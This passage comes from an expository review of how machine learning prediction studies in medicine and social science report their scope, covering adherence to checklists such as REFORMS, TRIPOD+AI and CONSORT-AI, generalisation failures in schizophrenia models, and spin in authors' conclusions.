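| Where it should not hold (8b) | The article names ways in which settings differ, but no particular setting where prediction should succeed |

Salganik and colleagues keep their conclusion close to this evidence, writing that the Challenge provides direct evidence about "only one setting". They think the result should concern officials who use predictive models in criminal justice and child protection, but they advise those officials to measure accuracy in their own setting, ideally with government records. Their answer to item 8b would still be more useful if it included a prediction, for example that income would be much easier to predict from one year to the next.

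In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why prediction was hard. They suggest the reasons may apply broadly. Under item 8a, that suggestion would count as a theoretical argument for external validity, which is weaker than a test on other families.

Cantrell and colleagues dealt with another limit, the small number of outcomes. The completed REFORMS checklist they published with their paper shows what following it can look like. They excluded 1,175 of the 1,659 candidate outcomes at age 15 and explained why. Several hundred of those excluded were follow-up questions that interviewers skipped for some families, so they covered different populations from the rest. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each of the remaining 484 outcomes. Most outcomes were not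 very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure typically did little better than a very simple one.

The study treats the 484 outcomes as a complete set of those in the survey that met its criteria, not as a random sample of all life outcomes, so an average across them describes only this survey's questions. The study greatly widens the range of outcomes but adds no new families, so it provides no further evidence about other populations. It is also weak evidence that outsiders have adopted REFORMS, because two of its four authors helped write the checklist.

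### Schizophrenia models that failed in other trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested whether models that predict patients' response to a drug in one clinical trial also work in another. They used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had data at the start and after four weeks. The models used 217 predictors, including psychiatric history, symptoms and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would meet standard criteria for remission at four weeks.

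Performance was measured as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Test data | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
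| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 shows the effect of the simplest form of leakage, testing a model on its own training data. A paper that reported 0.72 would overstate the model's accuracy even for other patients in the same trial. The further fall to 0.54 is a failure to generalise. A paper could correctly report 0.60 for patients like those in its trial, but not for "patients with schizophrenia" in general.

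The trials seemed well suited to such a wider claim. They used the same diagnostic criteria and symptom scale, and large companies and research contractors ran them. A team with data from only one of these trials could have written a persuasive answer to item 3g and still been wrong. Evidence from a separate trial, which item 8a encourages but does not require, would have revealed the problem.

Why the models failed is less clear. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much (one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults), that the trials may not have collected the right information, or that outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run. However, they found little evidence that models transferred reliably even between the most similar trials. Without knowing the cause, authors would struggle to specify under item 8b where they expect a model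 to fail.

Later studies found better results. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that predictions generalised after training on only 384 patients with 33 informative predictors. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, the predictions did not generalise even after training on 1,414 patients. The 217 predictors in Chekroud and colleagues' models may therefore have been part of the problem. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. When the researchers tested each model on the other group, balanced accuracy for remission was between 63.5% and 65.7%.

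These figures are modest, but they count against the idea that such models can never transfer. Chekroud and colleagues' abstract limits the finding to schizophrenia and says that generalisability "may" be limited, which fits the evidence. Their title is much broader, referring to clinical prediction models in general.

### What REFORMS excludes

REFORMS does not cover research on machine learning methods, where Kapoor and colleagues write that a model's performance is often itself the claim. If a team shows that a new training technique scores higher than an old one on a standard dataset, the result supports a claim about that dataset without needing a population of people or events. This is why an earlier checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has no question about the population of a claim. Kapoor and colleagues add that parts of REFORMS could still help when a benchmark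 (a standard test for comparing models) does not represent real problems but influences how people use models in science.

They also exclude predictive analytics, such as a social media company's predictions of which advertisements users will click. The company needs the model to work only on its own platform, and it soon finds out whether the predictions were right. The definition also excludes simulations and traditional statistical studies that aim to explain the world, because they do not rely on the performance of a machine learning model.

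Kapoor and colleagues count foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, as machine learning models, but leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful for studies that use them. They warn that results from these models are hard to reproduce because companies can change proprietary models without adequate notice and the same input may not always produce the same output. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for using large language models in health economics, includes REFORMS among the earlier checklists it reviews.

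The boundary therefore depends on the claim as well as the technique. A team may publish a benchmark score as methods research, but if they conclude from it that models can now reason like doctors, they need to say which doctors and cases they mean and explain why the benchmark represents them.

### Checking the answers

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) object that REFORMS relies on authors' own reports. A researcher who invented the results could complete all 32 items convincingly. They want conferences to require a tamper-evident record, signed by an independent service, that ties the reported numbers to a computation that was actually run.

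REFORMS asks for code and data so that others can in principle check the numbers, but checking them can take a lot of work. Kapoor and colleagues describe an attempt by editors to reproduce the results of 12 papers from the Fragile Families Challenge. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, the editors had succeeded with seven.

Keita and Homan are right that a checklist cannot detect fabrication, but their signed record would not detect an overbroad conclusion drawn from genuine numbers. A reviewer can often find such a conclusion without running any code, by comparing the population named under item 1a with the sampling frame, the exclusions and the paper's last paragraph.

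## How completely published studies report the required items

A checklist can limit a claim only if authors supply the information it requires. To find out whether they do, researchers compare published papers with a checklist and count the items each paper reports. A paper's adherence, which some researchers call concordance, is the share of applicable items it reports. Average adherence in reviews of medical AI papers ranges from about 28% to 90%, but much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count. How often papers report individual items, such as the setting or the system's version, is a better guide to whether readers can work out the scope of a claim.

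### How researchers score a paper

Most checklist items contain several requirements. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 against TRIPOD 2015. They used a form that splits each item into yes-or-no questions, and counted an item as reported only if every applicable answer was yes. Under this strict rule, for example, just 5% of titles met the whole title item. Although 91% named the predicted outcome, only 11% described the type of prediction study.

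Adherence for an item is the number of papers that report it divided by the number of papers to which it applies. Adherence for a paper is the number of items it reports divided by the number that apply to it. Both depend on how researchers treat partly reported items and items that do not apply. Suppose a paper on the invented eye model is checked against ten items. It reports five in full and two in part, and omits one. The other two do not apply.

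| Scoring rule | Items that do not apply are left out | Items that do not apply count as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Only full reporting counts | 5 of 8 (63%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Partial reporting earns half a point | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The choice of scoring rule can make a large difference. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, scored trial reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 12% of the reports fully described how the researchers had acquired and selected the system's input data, but on average each report answered 46% of the questions under that item. Ko and colleagues had to write the questions themselves because nobody has validated a scoring method for CONSORT-AI, and they acknowledge that different questions could give different results.

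Two teams can also apply the same checklist with very different strictness. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (Salama, Godinich and colleagues, 2025) scored 28 cancer papers against TRIPOD+AI and gave all of them credit for the title and abstract. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) used the same checklist on 22 papers and gave credit to 14% of the titles and none of the abstracts. Cancer researchers may write better abstracts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

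Some reviews change the list of required items. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns TRIPOD+AI into 56 questions worth a point each and reports a median score of 65% for 30 papers on oesophageal cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) rates the reporting as "good" in 41 of 75 papers on sepsis in intensive care, but readers cannot convert that rating into a percentage of items.

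*Quality of reporting of randomised controlled trials of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) covers 42 trials from 2015 to 2021, eight of which left out more than half of the items on the CONSORT-AI checklist. The checklist appeared only in September 2020, so many of the researchers could not have used it, and their scores are evidence of what they reported without it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (Yapıcı, 2026), a review of AI for joint replacement, does not combine two adherence studies because their instruments, units, periods and samples differed. This seems right, since comparisons are safest within one review, where the same people applied one rule to every paper. A lone scorer may still make the same mistakes throughout, so the better reviews have two people score each paper separately. This takes a lot of time, and *Using Large Language Models to Assess the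 Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes an attempt to use language models for some of the work.

### Randomised trials score 90% and leave out the version

In 2024, a team working with CONSORT-AI's authors published a review of 65 randomised trials. The review covered trials published by September 2022 and excluded any submitted to a journal before the checklist came out. The most common interventions were software that helps doctors spot lesions during endoscopy (13 trials), programs that enhance medical images (11), programs that classify images (nine) and chatbots (seven). Most trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 186 participants.

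Median adherence was 90% across all 51 items, 86% (12 of 14) for the AI-specific items, and 92% for the 37 items from CONSORT 2010.

A report can score highly on these totals and still omit important information. The most poorly reported AI-specific items were the algorithm's version, access to the system or its code, the eligibility criteria for input data, the handling of poor-quality data and the analysis of errors. A report that omitted all five but included everything else would cover 46 of 51 items, or 90%. A hospital could not tell from that report which software the researchers had tested or which images they had excluded.

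Every trial stated the system's intended use in the title or abstract, specified its output and explained how the output contributed to decisions. Only 20% gave the system's version, and 42% said whether others could obtain the system or its code. The reviewers point out that AI devices are coming to market on evidence published years earlier. If a study didn't name the version it tested, a buyer cannot tell how much the product has changed since. Only 31% of the reports met the item on access to the full trial protocol, so readers of the rest would struggle to check whether the researchers had departed from their plan.

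The scoring was also fairly generous. The reviewers counted an item as reported if it did not apply. CONSORT-AI requires the title or abstract to mention AI and name the type of model, but the reviewers gave credit for mentioning AI alone because they found that abstracts frequently omitted the type.

Only ten of the 65 trials cited CONSORT-AI, and 41 cited no reporting guideline at all. Adherence varied with what the authors cited and what the journal required:

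| Group of trials | Number | Median adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Authors cited CONSORT-AI | 10 | 96% |
| Authors cited only CONSORT 2010 | 9 | 92% |
| Authors cited CONSORT-EHEALTH, for online health programmes | 5 | 90% |
| Authors cited no guideline | 41 | 84% |
| Journal required CONSORT-AI | 2 | 100% |
| Journal did not require CONSORT-AI | 63 | 90% |
| Journal required CONSORT 2010 | 30 | 92% |
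| Journal did not require CONSORT 2010 | 35 | 82% |

This table does not prove that requiring a checklist works. The 100% comes from just two trials, because only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI (a third recommended it). Careful authors may also be more likely both to cite a guideline and to report fully. Trials in journals that required CONSORT 2010 also reported more of the AI-specific items (a median of 86% against 79%), although CONSORT 2010 does not contain those items, which suggests that something other than the checklist affects reporting. The reviewers suggest that such journals may have stricter editors. A survey of published trials cannot separate these explanations the way an experiment that randomly assigns papers to a checklist can.

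### When an item does not fit the system

An item may be missing because it is hard to apply to the system being tested. The reviewers had trouble applying CONSORT-AI's item on performance errors to chatbots and other digital therapies, such as programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, counselling or rehabilitation. If software calls a growth harmless and a biopsy finds cancer, researchers can count that as an error. It is much less clear what counts as an error in a conversation about anxiety. Some responses are obviously nonsensical, but others may be subtly unhelpful, and there is no test comparable to a biopsy to check them against. Few of these trials analysed errors. The reviewers suggest that authors could instead report any harm the system caused, including greater harm to some groups than others, though they expect such effects to be hard to detect.

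They also disagreed with each other about two items on input data, because authors often did not make clear whether they were describing the criteria for accepting data or the handling of bad data already accepted. Some endoscopy software automatically discards images it cannot process, which is good for safety but may leave authors with nothing to report under the second item.

Ko and colleagues found much larger problems of this kind in trials of generative AI. They reviewed 74 reports, published up to April 2026, on 73 trials with 24,150 participants in total. All but one of the reports concerned a large language model, and most of the systems used a GPT model from OpenAI. The table compares their results with those for the earlier trials where both reviews give a figure.

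| CONSORT-AI item | 65 trials published by September 2022 | 74 reports on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 99% |
| Output of the system | 100% | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Version | 20% | 23% |

Ko and colleagues scored more strictly, so the drop in the third row may exaggerate the difference between the two groups of trials. The figures for access and version are very similar even though the trials tested different kinds of system and the reviewers used different rules, so those reporting gaps are more likely to be real.

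Ko and colleagues gave full credit for reporting the model version only if the report also covered earlier studies and changes during the trial, as CONSORT-AI requires. A report that gives the version only as "GPT-4" gets partial credit, but OpenAI has released several models under that name, and they perform differently. Reporting of the version did not differ between any of the groups they compared, including reports that cited CONSORT-AI and those that did not.

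Reports were least complete on the three items about input data. Only 4% fully described the eligibility criteria for input data, and 12% fully described how the researchers had acquired and selected the data. None fully described how the researchers had handled poor-quality or missing data, and the average score on that item was 5% even with credit for each answered question. Ko and colleagues attribute the low scores to the items themselves as well as to the trial authors. CONSORT-AI's developers had in mind data such as scans, which researchers can check against a minimum resolution. In most of the chatbot trials, participants typed freely during the trial, so the researchers had no set of inputs to screen.

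That does not excuse every omission. A team can still report which languages the system accepted, whether participants had to use a template, and what information they were told not to enter. These details determine whether a result would apply to other users. Ko and colleagues recommend that researchers who deliberately allow free conversation say so and acknowledge the consequences.

Reports on systems for patients and other laypeople also often omitted details about how people used the output. Only six of 38 fully covered this item, compared with all 23 reports on systems for clinicians. Ko and colleagues' questions under the item include what expertise, training or instructions users needed to interpret the output. A chatbot might help people who have had a 20-minute introduction and mislead those who have not, and readers of most of these reports would not learn which group the trial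 had studied.

Researchers who used a ready-made commercial product were also less likely to describe how they set it up. Only five of 37 such reports fully described how the system was integrated into the trial, compared with 12 of 32 on customised systems and all three on purpose-built ones. Ko and colleagues suspect that researchers think a familiar product needs no explanation.

The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference remained statistically significant for only two items, access to the system and people's role in handling the input data.

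*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) covers 19 published trials in a narrower field. Ko and colleagues cite its result as 65% of applicable items adequately reported, which is between the results of the other two reviews.

### Prediction models report much less

Papers on prediction models report a much smaller share of the required items than trial papers do. Among the 152 papers that Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked, median adherence to TRIPOD 2015 was 39%, and the highest was 65%. No abstract was complete. Only five papers reported following TRIPOD, although it had been available for at least three years. About 70% reported discrimination but only 12.5% reported calibration, so readers of most papers could not detect a model that, like the invented surgical one, ranks patients well but predicts twice their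 actual risk.

Machine learning does not seem to be the main reason for these low scores. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, which excluded machine learning, found that a median of 44% of the required items were reported across 170 models. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* reviewed 62 cancer papers and found a median of 41%. Researchers were already leaving out much the same information before they adopted machine learning.

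The covid-19 review appears to contradict this. Partheniadis and colleagues examined 53 papers, published between 2020 and 2023, that developed a model and tested it internally and externally. Average adherence was 28% for the 22 machine learning papers and 38% for the 31 papers on conventional models, a statistically significant difference. But they scored the machine learning papers against TRIPOD+AI and the conventional ones against TRIPOD 2015. TRIPOD+AI has extra items, and some of the items it kept from the 2015 version are stricter. It also came out in April 2024, after every paper in the review.

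The discussion section shows how much the change of checklist can matter. Under TRIPOD 2015, 97% of the conventional papers gave an adequate overall interpretation of their results, while none of the machine learning papers did under TRIPOD+AI. The machine learning papers surely all interpreted their results in some way, but only the newer item covers fairness. On items that are similar in both checklists, the machine learning papers did not consistently do worse. More of them reported eligibility criteria in full (64% against 42%), and slightly more defined the outcome (36% against 29%), though chance could explain both differences. Partheniadis and colleagues advise caution in comparing the totals. One of them scored the papers alone, after agreeing with a colleague more than 90% of the time on a tenth of the sample.

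More recent reviews give higher totals. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, a 2026 review of 13 papers on chronic lung disease, reports an average of 54% against TRIPOD+AI, and Salama and colleagues report 60%. These totals don't show whether reporting has improved since the 39% of 2018 and 2019, because the newer reviews cover different diseases and use another checklist, and Salama and colleagues included papers from as early as 2002.

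*Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* found median adherence of 57% to the older TRIPOD checklist across 140 papers. Only six of them cited it. *European Radiology* advises authors to consult TRIPOD but does not require it, and four of its 96 papers cited it. *Radiology*'s instructions did not mention TRIPOD, and two of its 42 papers cited it. The advice appears to have made no difference to citation, though the numbers are small.

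### Before and after TRIPOD+AI

A better way to look for improvement is to use the same items to score papers from before and after a guideline. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* does this for the 522 orthopaedic abstracts, 214 from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI and 308 from the 18 months after.

| Information in the abstract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which performance measures the researchers used | 96.7% | 98.4% |
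| Number of participants and number of outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Performance with confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Authors gave the number of outcome events somewhat more often than before, but the number of participants somewhat less often.

The study is weak evidence that TRIPOD+AI has failed. Many of the later papers were probably under way or already submitted to a journal when the guideline came out. The published counts for participants and events are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 16, so the study could have missed a useful improvement. A single rater screened and scored all the abstracts, so errors may have gone unnoticed. The study also covers only abstracts, and none of its four items concerns the population or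 setting, so authors could have begun to describe these more fully without affecting the results.

An earlier comparison gives little reason to expect quick change. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite a study of conventional prediction models in seven leading general medical journals, where adherence was 74% before TRIPOD 2015 and 76% after it. Adherence in those papers was already much higher than in most, so they had less room to improve.

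### Studies of the newer checklists

No study of adherence to STARD-AI seems to have appeared by December 2026, when the checklist was only 15 months old. Researchers need time to run and publish such studies, and others need time to collect the results. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that STARD-AI's effect will depend on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

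Researchers have begun to check published studies against DECIDE-AI. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, one investigator gave papers a point for each reported item or subitem, up to 28. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* counts how many of the AI-specific items each study addressed. It found only six eligible studies among 5,987 search results, too few to reveal much about early clinical studies in general.

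For REFORMS, the completed checklist from Cantrell and colleagues is a single example, so it is no guide to what other researchers would do.

### Naming a use and showing that the data fit it

Reporting of the items that matter most for scope varies far more than the totals do. This table gives the share of prediction model papers that fully reported each item.

| Item | Machine learning, 2018–2019 (TRIPOD 2015) | Covid-19, conventional (TRIPOD 2015) | Covid-19, machine learning (TRIPOD+AI) |
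|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 98% | 90% | 23% (also why the authors chose the data and how representative they are) |
| Setting | 70% | 90% | 73% |
| Eligibility criteria | 69% | 42% | 64% |
| Definition of the outcome | 47% | 29% | 36% |
| Differences between development and evaluation data | 53% (10 of 19) | 3% (1 of 31) | 9% (2 of 22) |
| Target population, purpose and users | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | 9% (2 of 22) |
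| Limitations | 95% | 94% | 86% |

Authors usually name the hospital or database that supplied their data, and most describe the setting. Far fewer fully define the outcome, and a buyer of Epic's original sepsis model needed that definition to see that the model predicted billed cases. Only 4% of the papers that Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked fully reported the flow of participants, so readers of the rest could not follow how the researchers got from everyone who entered the study to the patients they analysed.

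The first row suggests that naming a source of data is easier than justifying it. Nine in ten conventional papers on covid-19 met the older item, but fewer than a quarter of the machine learning papers met the newer one, which also requires that justification. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differ and one has only 22 papers. Still, it seems unlikely that the gap arose only because the machine learning papers named their sources less often.

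Similarly, nearly all the trials stated an intended use, but only 4% of the generative AI reports gave full eligibility criteria for the input data. An author can state a use in a few words of the title, such as "a chatbot for anxious students". To show that the trial's data fit that use, the author has to know what those students typed and compare it with what other students would type. CONSORT-AI does not directly require that comparison, so even a report that scored 100% might omit it.

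Papers on prediction models often leave out the intended use, so readers have nothing to compare the data with. Only two of the 22 machine learning papers on covid-19 fully described the target population, the model's purpose, its place in care and its users. Ko and colleagues found that 80% of trial reports stated both the purpose and the users in the introduction. Researchers running a trial have to decide who will operate the system before they start, but a team that builds a model from old records can publish it without ever choosing a user.

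Many papers also omit information readers need to interpret an external evaluation. In 86 of 150 publications on AI for joint replacement, Yapıcı could not tell whether the evaluation data came from a later period than the development data. In the chronic lung disease review, differences between training and evaluation data were also among the poorly reported items.

*Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* shows the same pattern in nine studies of language models that extract facts from breast cancer pathology reports. All nine fully reported their eligibility criteria and eight adequately described their data source, but only one fully reported how it had addressed fairness, meaning whether the model worked equally well for different groups of patients.

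Under STARD-AI, authors report whether their dataset has the distribution of disease expected in the intended population. Their answers would show much more directly whether studies that name a use also match their data to it, but authors can meet the item by answering "no". Authors similarly get credit for discussing limitations, as almost all do, regardless of what the abstract recommends.

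## Whether authors' conclusions stay within what was tested

Authors can report every item on a checklist and still recommend their system for patients and clinics unlike any in the study. Researchers treat such a recommendation as a form of spin. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) defines spin as any practice, conscious or unconscious, that leads readers to misinterpret or overinterpret a study's findings, usually by making them look better than the design and results justify. Authors may do this without meaning to mislead, for example because they have little experience with prediction models or because journals prefer positive results.

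### Three types of spin

A classification described in *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* divides spin into three types. In the invented study of eye photographs, they might look like this:

- Misleading reporting omits or poorly describes methods or results. The authors find that the model raises twice as many false alarms as the usual screening, but in the abstract they give only the number of cases it found.
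- Misleading interpretation distorts what the results mean. The difference between the model and the usual screening could easily be due to chance, but the authors call the model "superior".
- Inappropriate extrapolation extends the findings beyond the evidence. The authors tested the model at twelve primary care clinics, but they recommend it for hospitals everywhere.

Only three of the classification's 21 criteria for abstracts concern extrapolation, the kind of spin most relevant to scope. An overall rate of spin is therefore a poor measure of how often authors extend their conclusions to too wide a population or setting.

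SPIN-PM adapts the idea to clinical prediction models. Eight researchers agreed on it over a series of meetings, without a Delphi survey. It lists seven spin practices, three of which involve unjustified claims about where a model will work. In these, authors recommend a model for routine care without mentioning that it needs external validation, or claim that it extends to a different outcome, setting or population without having tested this. For example, one team that had only developed a model wrote that it could be extended to other ailments arising from metabolic syndrome.

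The third practice is to dismiss someone else's model because it performed poorly in one sample, often to justify building a new one. This negative conclusion is also too broad for the test behind it. The second team in the surgical example would make this mistake if they rejected the model for predicting twice the observed risk, since halving its predictions would have corrected the error.

A practice counts as spin under SPIN-PM only if readers can confirm a mismatch between the study and the authors' description of it. Omissions that prevent readers from checking, such as reporting the c statistic without calibration, count as "facilitators" of spin. The framework lists 14 facilitators.

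### Prediction models recommended without an outside test

The main evidence on AI papers comes from three reviews of studies published by the end of 2019. The broadest is Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, which covers 152 studies of machine learning prediction models from any medical specialty. These appear to be the same 152 papers the team checked earlier against TRIPOD 2015.

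In 21 of the abstracts, the authors recommended their model for daily practice, and 20 of those models had no external validation. Such recommendations were much more common in the main text, where 74 of 133 studies (56%) recommended clinical use without external validation. Of the 71 abstracts that reported discrimination, 53 gave no confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty.

A test at one similar hospital counts as external validation even if the authors then recommend the model worldwide, so the 56% could exclude some overbroad claims.

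In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) examined 62 papers from the first eight months of 2019 that developed a model to predict outcomes in cancer, 14 of which also included an external validation. SPIN-PM did not yet exist, so they adapted a scheme from research on prognostic factors, which are individual characteristics linked to patients' outcomes. They searched each paper for words such as "novel", "excellent" and "accurate", then read the context to judge whether the methods and results justified them.

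They found unjustified strong language in 35 papers (56%). It appeared in four titles (6%), 17 abstracts (27%), 15 results sections (24%), 14 discussions (23%) and nine conclusions (15%). These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and a model wrongly described as "novel" may still have a properly limited claim. What the authors recommended doing next is more relevant to scope:

| Recommended next step | Abstract | Main text |
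|---|---|---|
| Use the model in clinical practice | 12 (19%) | 11 (18%) |
| Test it in a different setting or population | 4 (6%) | 21 (34%) |
| Other further study | 6 (10%) | 23 (37%) |
| Unclear or not reported | 40 (65%) | 7 (11%) |

Recommendations for clinical use were about as common in the abstracts as in the main text, but most of the calls for testing elsewhere were missing from the abstracts. Anyone reading only the abstracts would therefore get a misleading impression of how ready these models were. Of the 11 papers that recommended clinical use in the main text, six had no external validation and only three had evaluated calibration. None had measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm.

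In 19 of the 32 papers that mentioned a previously published model, authors also claimed that their new model was better. Only one of the 32 formally compared the models in a validation analysis. The others compared their performance figures with those in the earlier model's original paper. Those figures came from different patients, so the new model may have scored higher only because its patients varied more.

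### Claims that AI matches doctors

A claim that AI performs as well as doctors should specify which doctors it covers, as well as which patients. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning systems with clinicians at reading medical images. The AI was described as at least comparable to the clinicians in 61 of the abstracts (75%), and as superior in 23 of those.

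The evidence was usually much narrower than these claims. Only six studies tested the system in a working clinical environment, and the median number of experts in the comparison was four. Four radiologists at one hospital may read scans much better or worse than radiologists in general, so testing the AI on thousands of images would not make the comparison representative.

Authors seldom warned readers of the need for more realistic tests. Only nine abstracts included a call for further prospective trials, and none of the 23 that claimed superiority did. Limited space in abstracts doesn't fully explain this, because only 31 papers (38%) included such a call even in the discussion section. In seven papers, the authors claimed that the algorithm was ready for clinical use, but only two of those algorithms had been tested prospectively in a real clinical setting. One team had tested its system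 only on past data, but its abstract included the address of a website where patients could upload their own eye scans.

A paper can omit a call for trials without claiming too much. For example, "The system was as accurate as four dermatologists on these 300 photographs" could be a fair conclusion on its own. Nagendran and colleagues' counts are therefore better evidence that authors left out warnings than that every comparison was overstated.

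Still, one of the two randomised trials they describe shows why the warnings matter. An AI system for diagnosing childhood cataracts had been 98% accurate in an earlier non-randomised study. In a trial with 350 patients at eye clinics, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The accuracy of its treatment recommendations fell from 93% to 71%, compared with 97% for the consultants. The other trial had a better result, with endoscopists finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 29% of patients with the AI system and 20% without it.

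### More recent research on spin

All three reviews cover papers published before the first AI checklist, so they cannot show whether the checklists have made authors more careful. They also do not show that AI papers are unusually prone to spin. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, which covers medical interventions in general, found at least one type of spin in 84% of 128 abstracts. Less than half of that spin was extrapolation. The most common type was causal language, such as stating that a drug "increases" oxygen levels based on a before-and-after study of seven patients.

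Some newer studies use language models to find spin. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) does this for abstracts on psychiatric treatment, and *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* compares GPT models and prompts on cancer trials. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare-Associated Infection Prediction* is a plan for a review that will apply SPIN-PM to AI models for intensive care, but it has no results yet. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of spin in papers about medical language models themselves. The rates from 2019 may not apply to those papers, since many of them test a ready-made chatbot rather than develop a model.

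### What the checklists require of a conclusion

None of the five checklists forbids a broad conclusion after a narrow test. The invented eye study can show how broad a conclusion each one allows. Its authors tested the model in primary care and want to recommend it to every hospital.

| Checklist | What authors must address | How they could comply and still recommend the model to every hospital |
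|---|---|---|
| CONSORT, used with CONSORT-AI | An interpretation consistent with the results; limitations, including generalisability | Point out that the results favour the model, and mention briefly that all the clinics were in primary care |
| TRIPOD+AI | An overall interpretation; limitations; next steps for research | Interpret the results favourably, list the choice of clinics as a limitation and propose a follow-up study in hospitals |
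| STARD-AI | Limitations; implications for practice, including the intended use | Name screening in hospitals as an intended use |
| DECIDE-AI | Whether the results support the intended use | Define the intended use as "supporting eye care" |
| REFORMS | Evidence that the finding applies elsewhere; contexts where it should not hold | Argue that hospital patients are similar, and name only an irrelevant context, such as eye photographs of animals |

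CONSORT comes closest to prohibiting overly broad conclusions, because it requires conclusions to be consistent with the results. Most of the other items require authors to discuss a subject, which they can do however broad their conclusion is. But CONSORT does not define "consistent". A reviewer might object that the results came only from primary care, and the authors could reply that their conclusion is consistent because the model did outperform the usual screening.

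Dhiman and colleagues judged the conclusion consistent with the results in 52 of the 62 cancer papers, although more than half contained unjustified strong language somewhere. These figures suggest that consistency may be a fairly easy standard to meet.

Under REFORMS, an honest answer about where the eye study's finding is expected to fail might be "hospitals whose patients have more advanced disease". If the same paper still recommended the model to every hospital, it would contradict that answer.

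A ban on going beyond the test conditions would be too strict. Every practical use of a study involves some extrapolation, even if only to next year's patients, and authors may have good reasons to expect a similar result elsewhere. They need to be able to write that the model might help in hospitals and that someone should test it there. It is harder to separate such statements from a recommendation that hospitals adopt the model. In their account of SPIN-PM, Andaur Navarro and colleagues observe that reporting guidelines cover what to write, but that there is little guidance on how to write it.

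SPIN-PM partly fills this gap because the spin practices it lists include recommending routine use without calling for external validation. Its developers acknowledge that judging spin will remain partly subjective, and they did not design the framework as a scoring tool. Journal editors could use it to question a conclusion, but two editors might reach different decisions about the same paper.

### Whether readers correct an overstated claim

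Overbroad conclusions might do little harm if the paper describes the test fully. The hospital manager might read the methods, see that all the clinics were in primary care and disregard the recommendation. Several experiments have tested how readers respond to spin and to stated limitations, though none used papers on medical AI.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote 30 abstracts of cancer trials to remove spin. The trials had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcomes, but the abstracts overstated the benefit. The paper reproduces one abstract with its rewrite. The original gives a p value of 0.43 for the main outcome, which means the difference could easily be due to chance, but concludes that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with results "slightly favoring"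 it.

The participants, who were clinicians and cancer researchers, rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 when they read the version with spin. They had figures they could have used to correct the claim, but on average they did not fully do so. The effect was small, however, and they also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, so they may have partly noticed the spin. Some of the rewritten abstracts also included results missing from the originals, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

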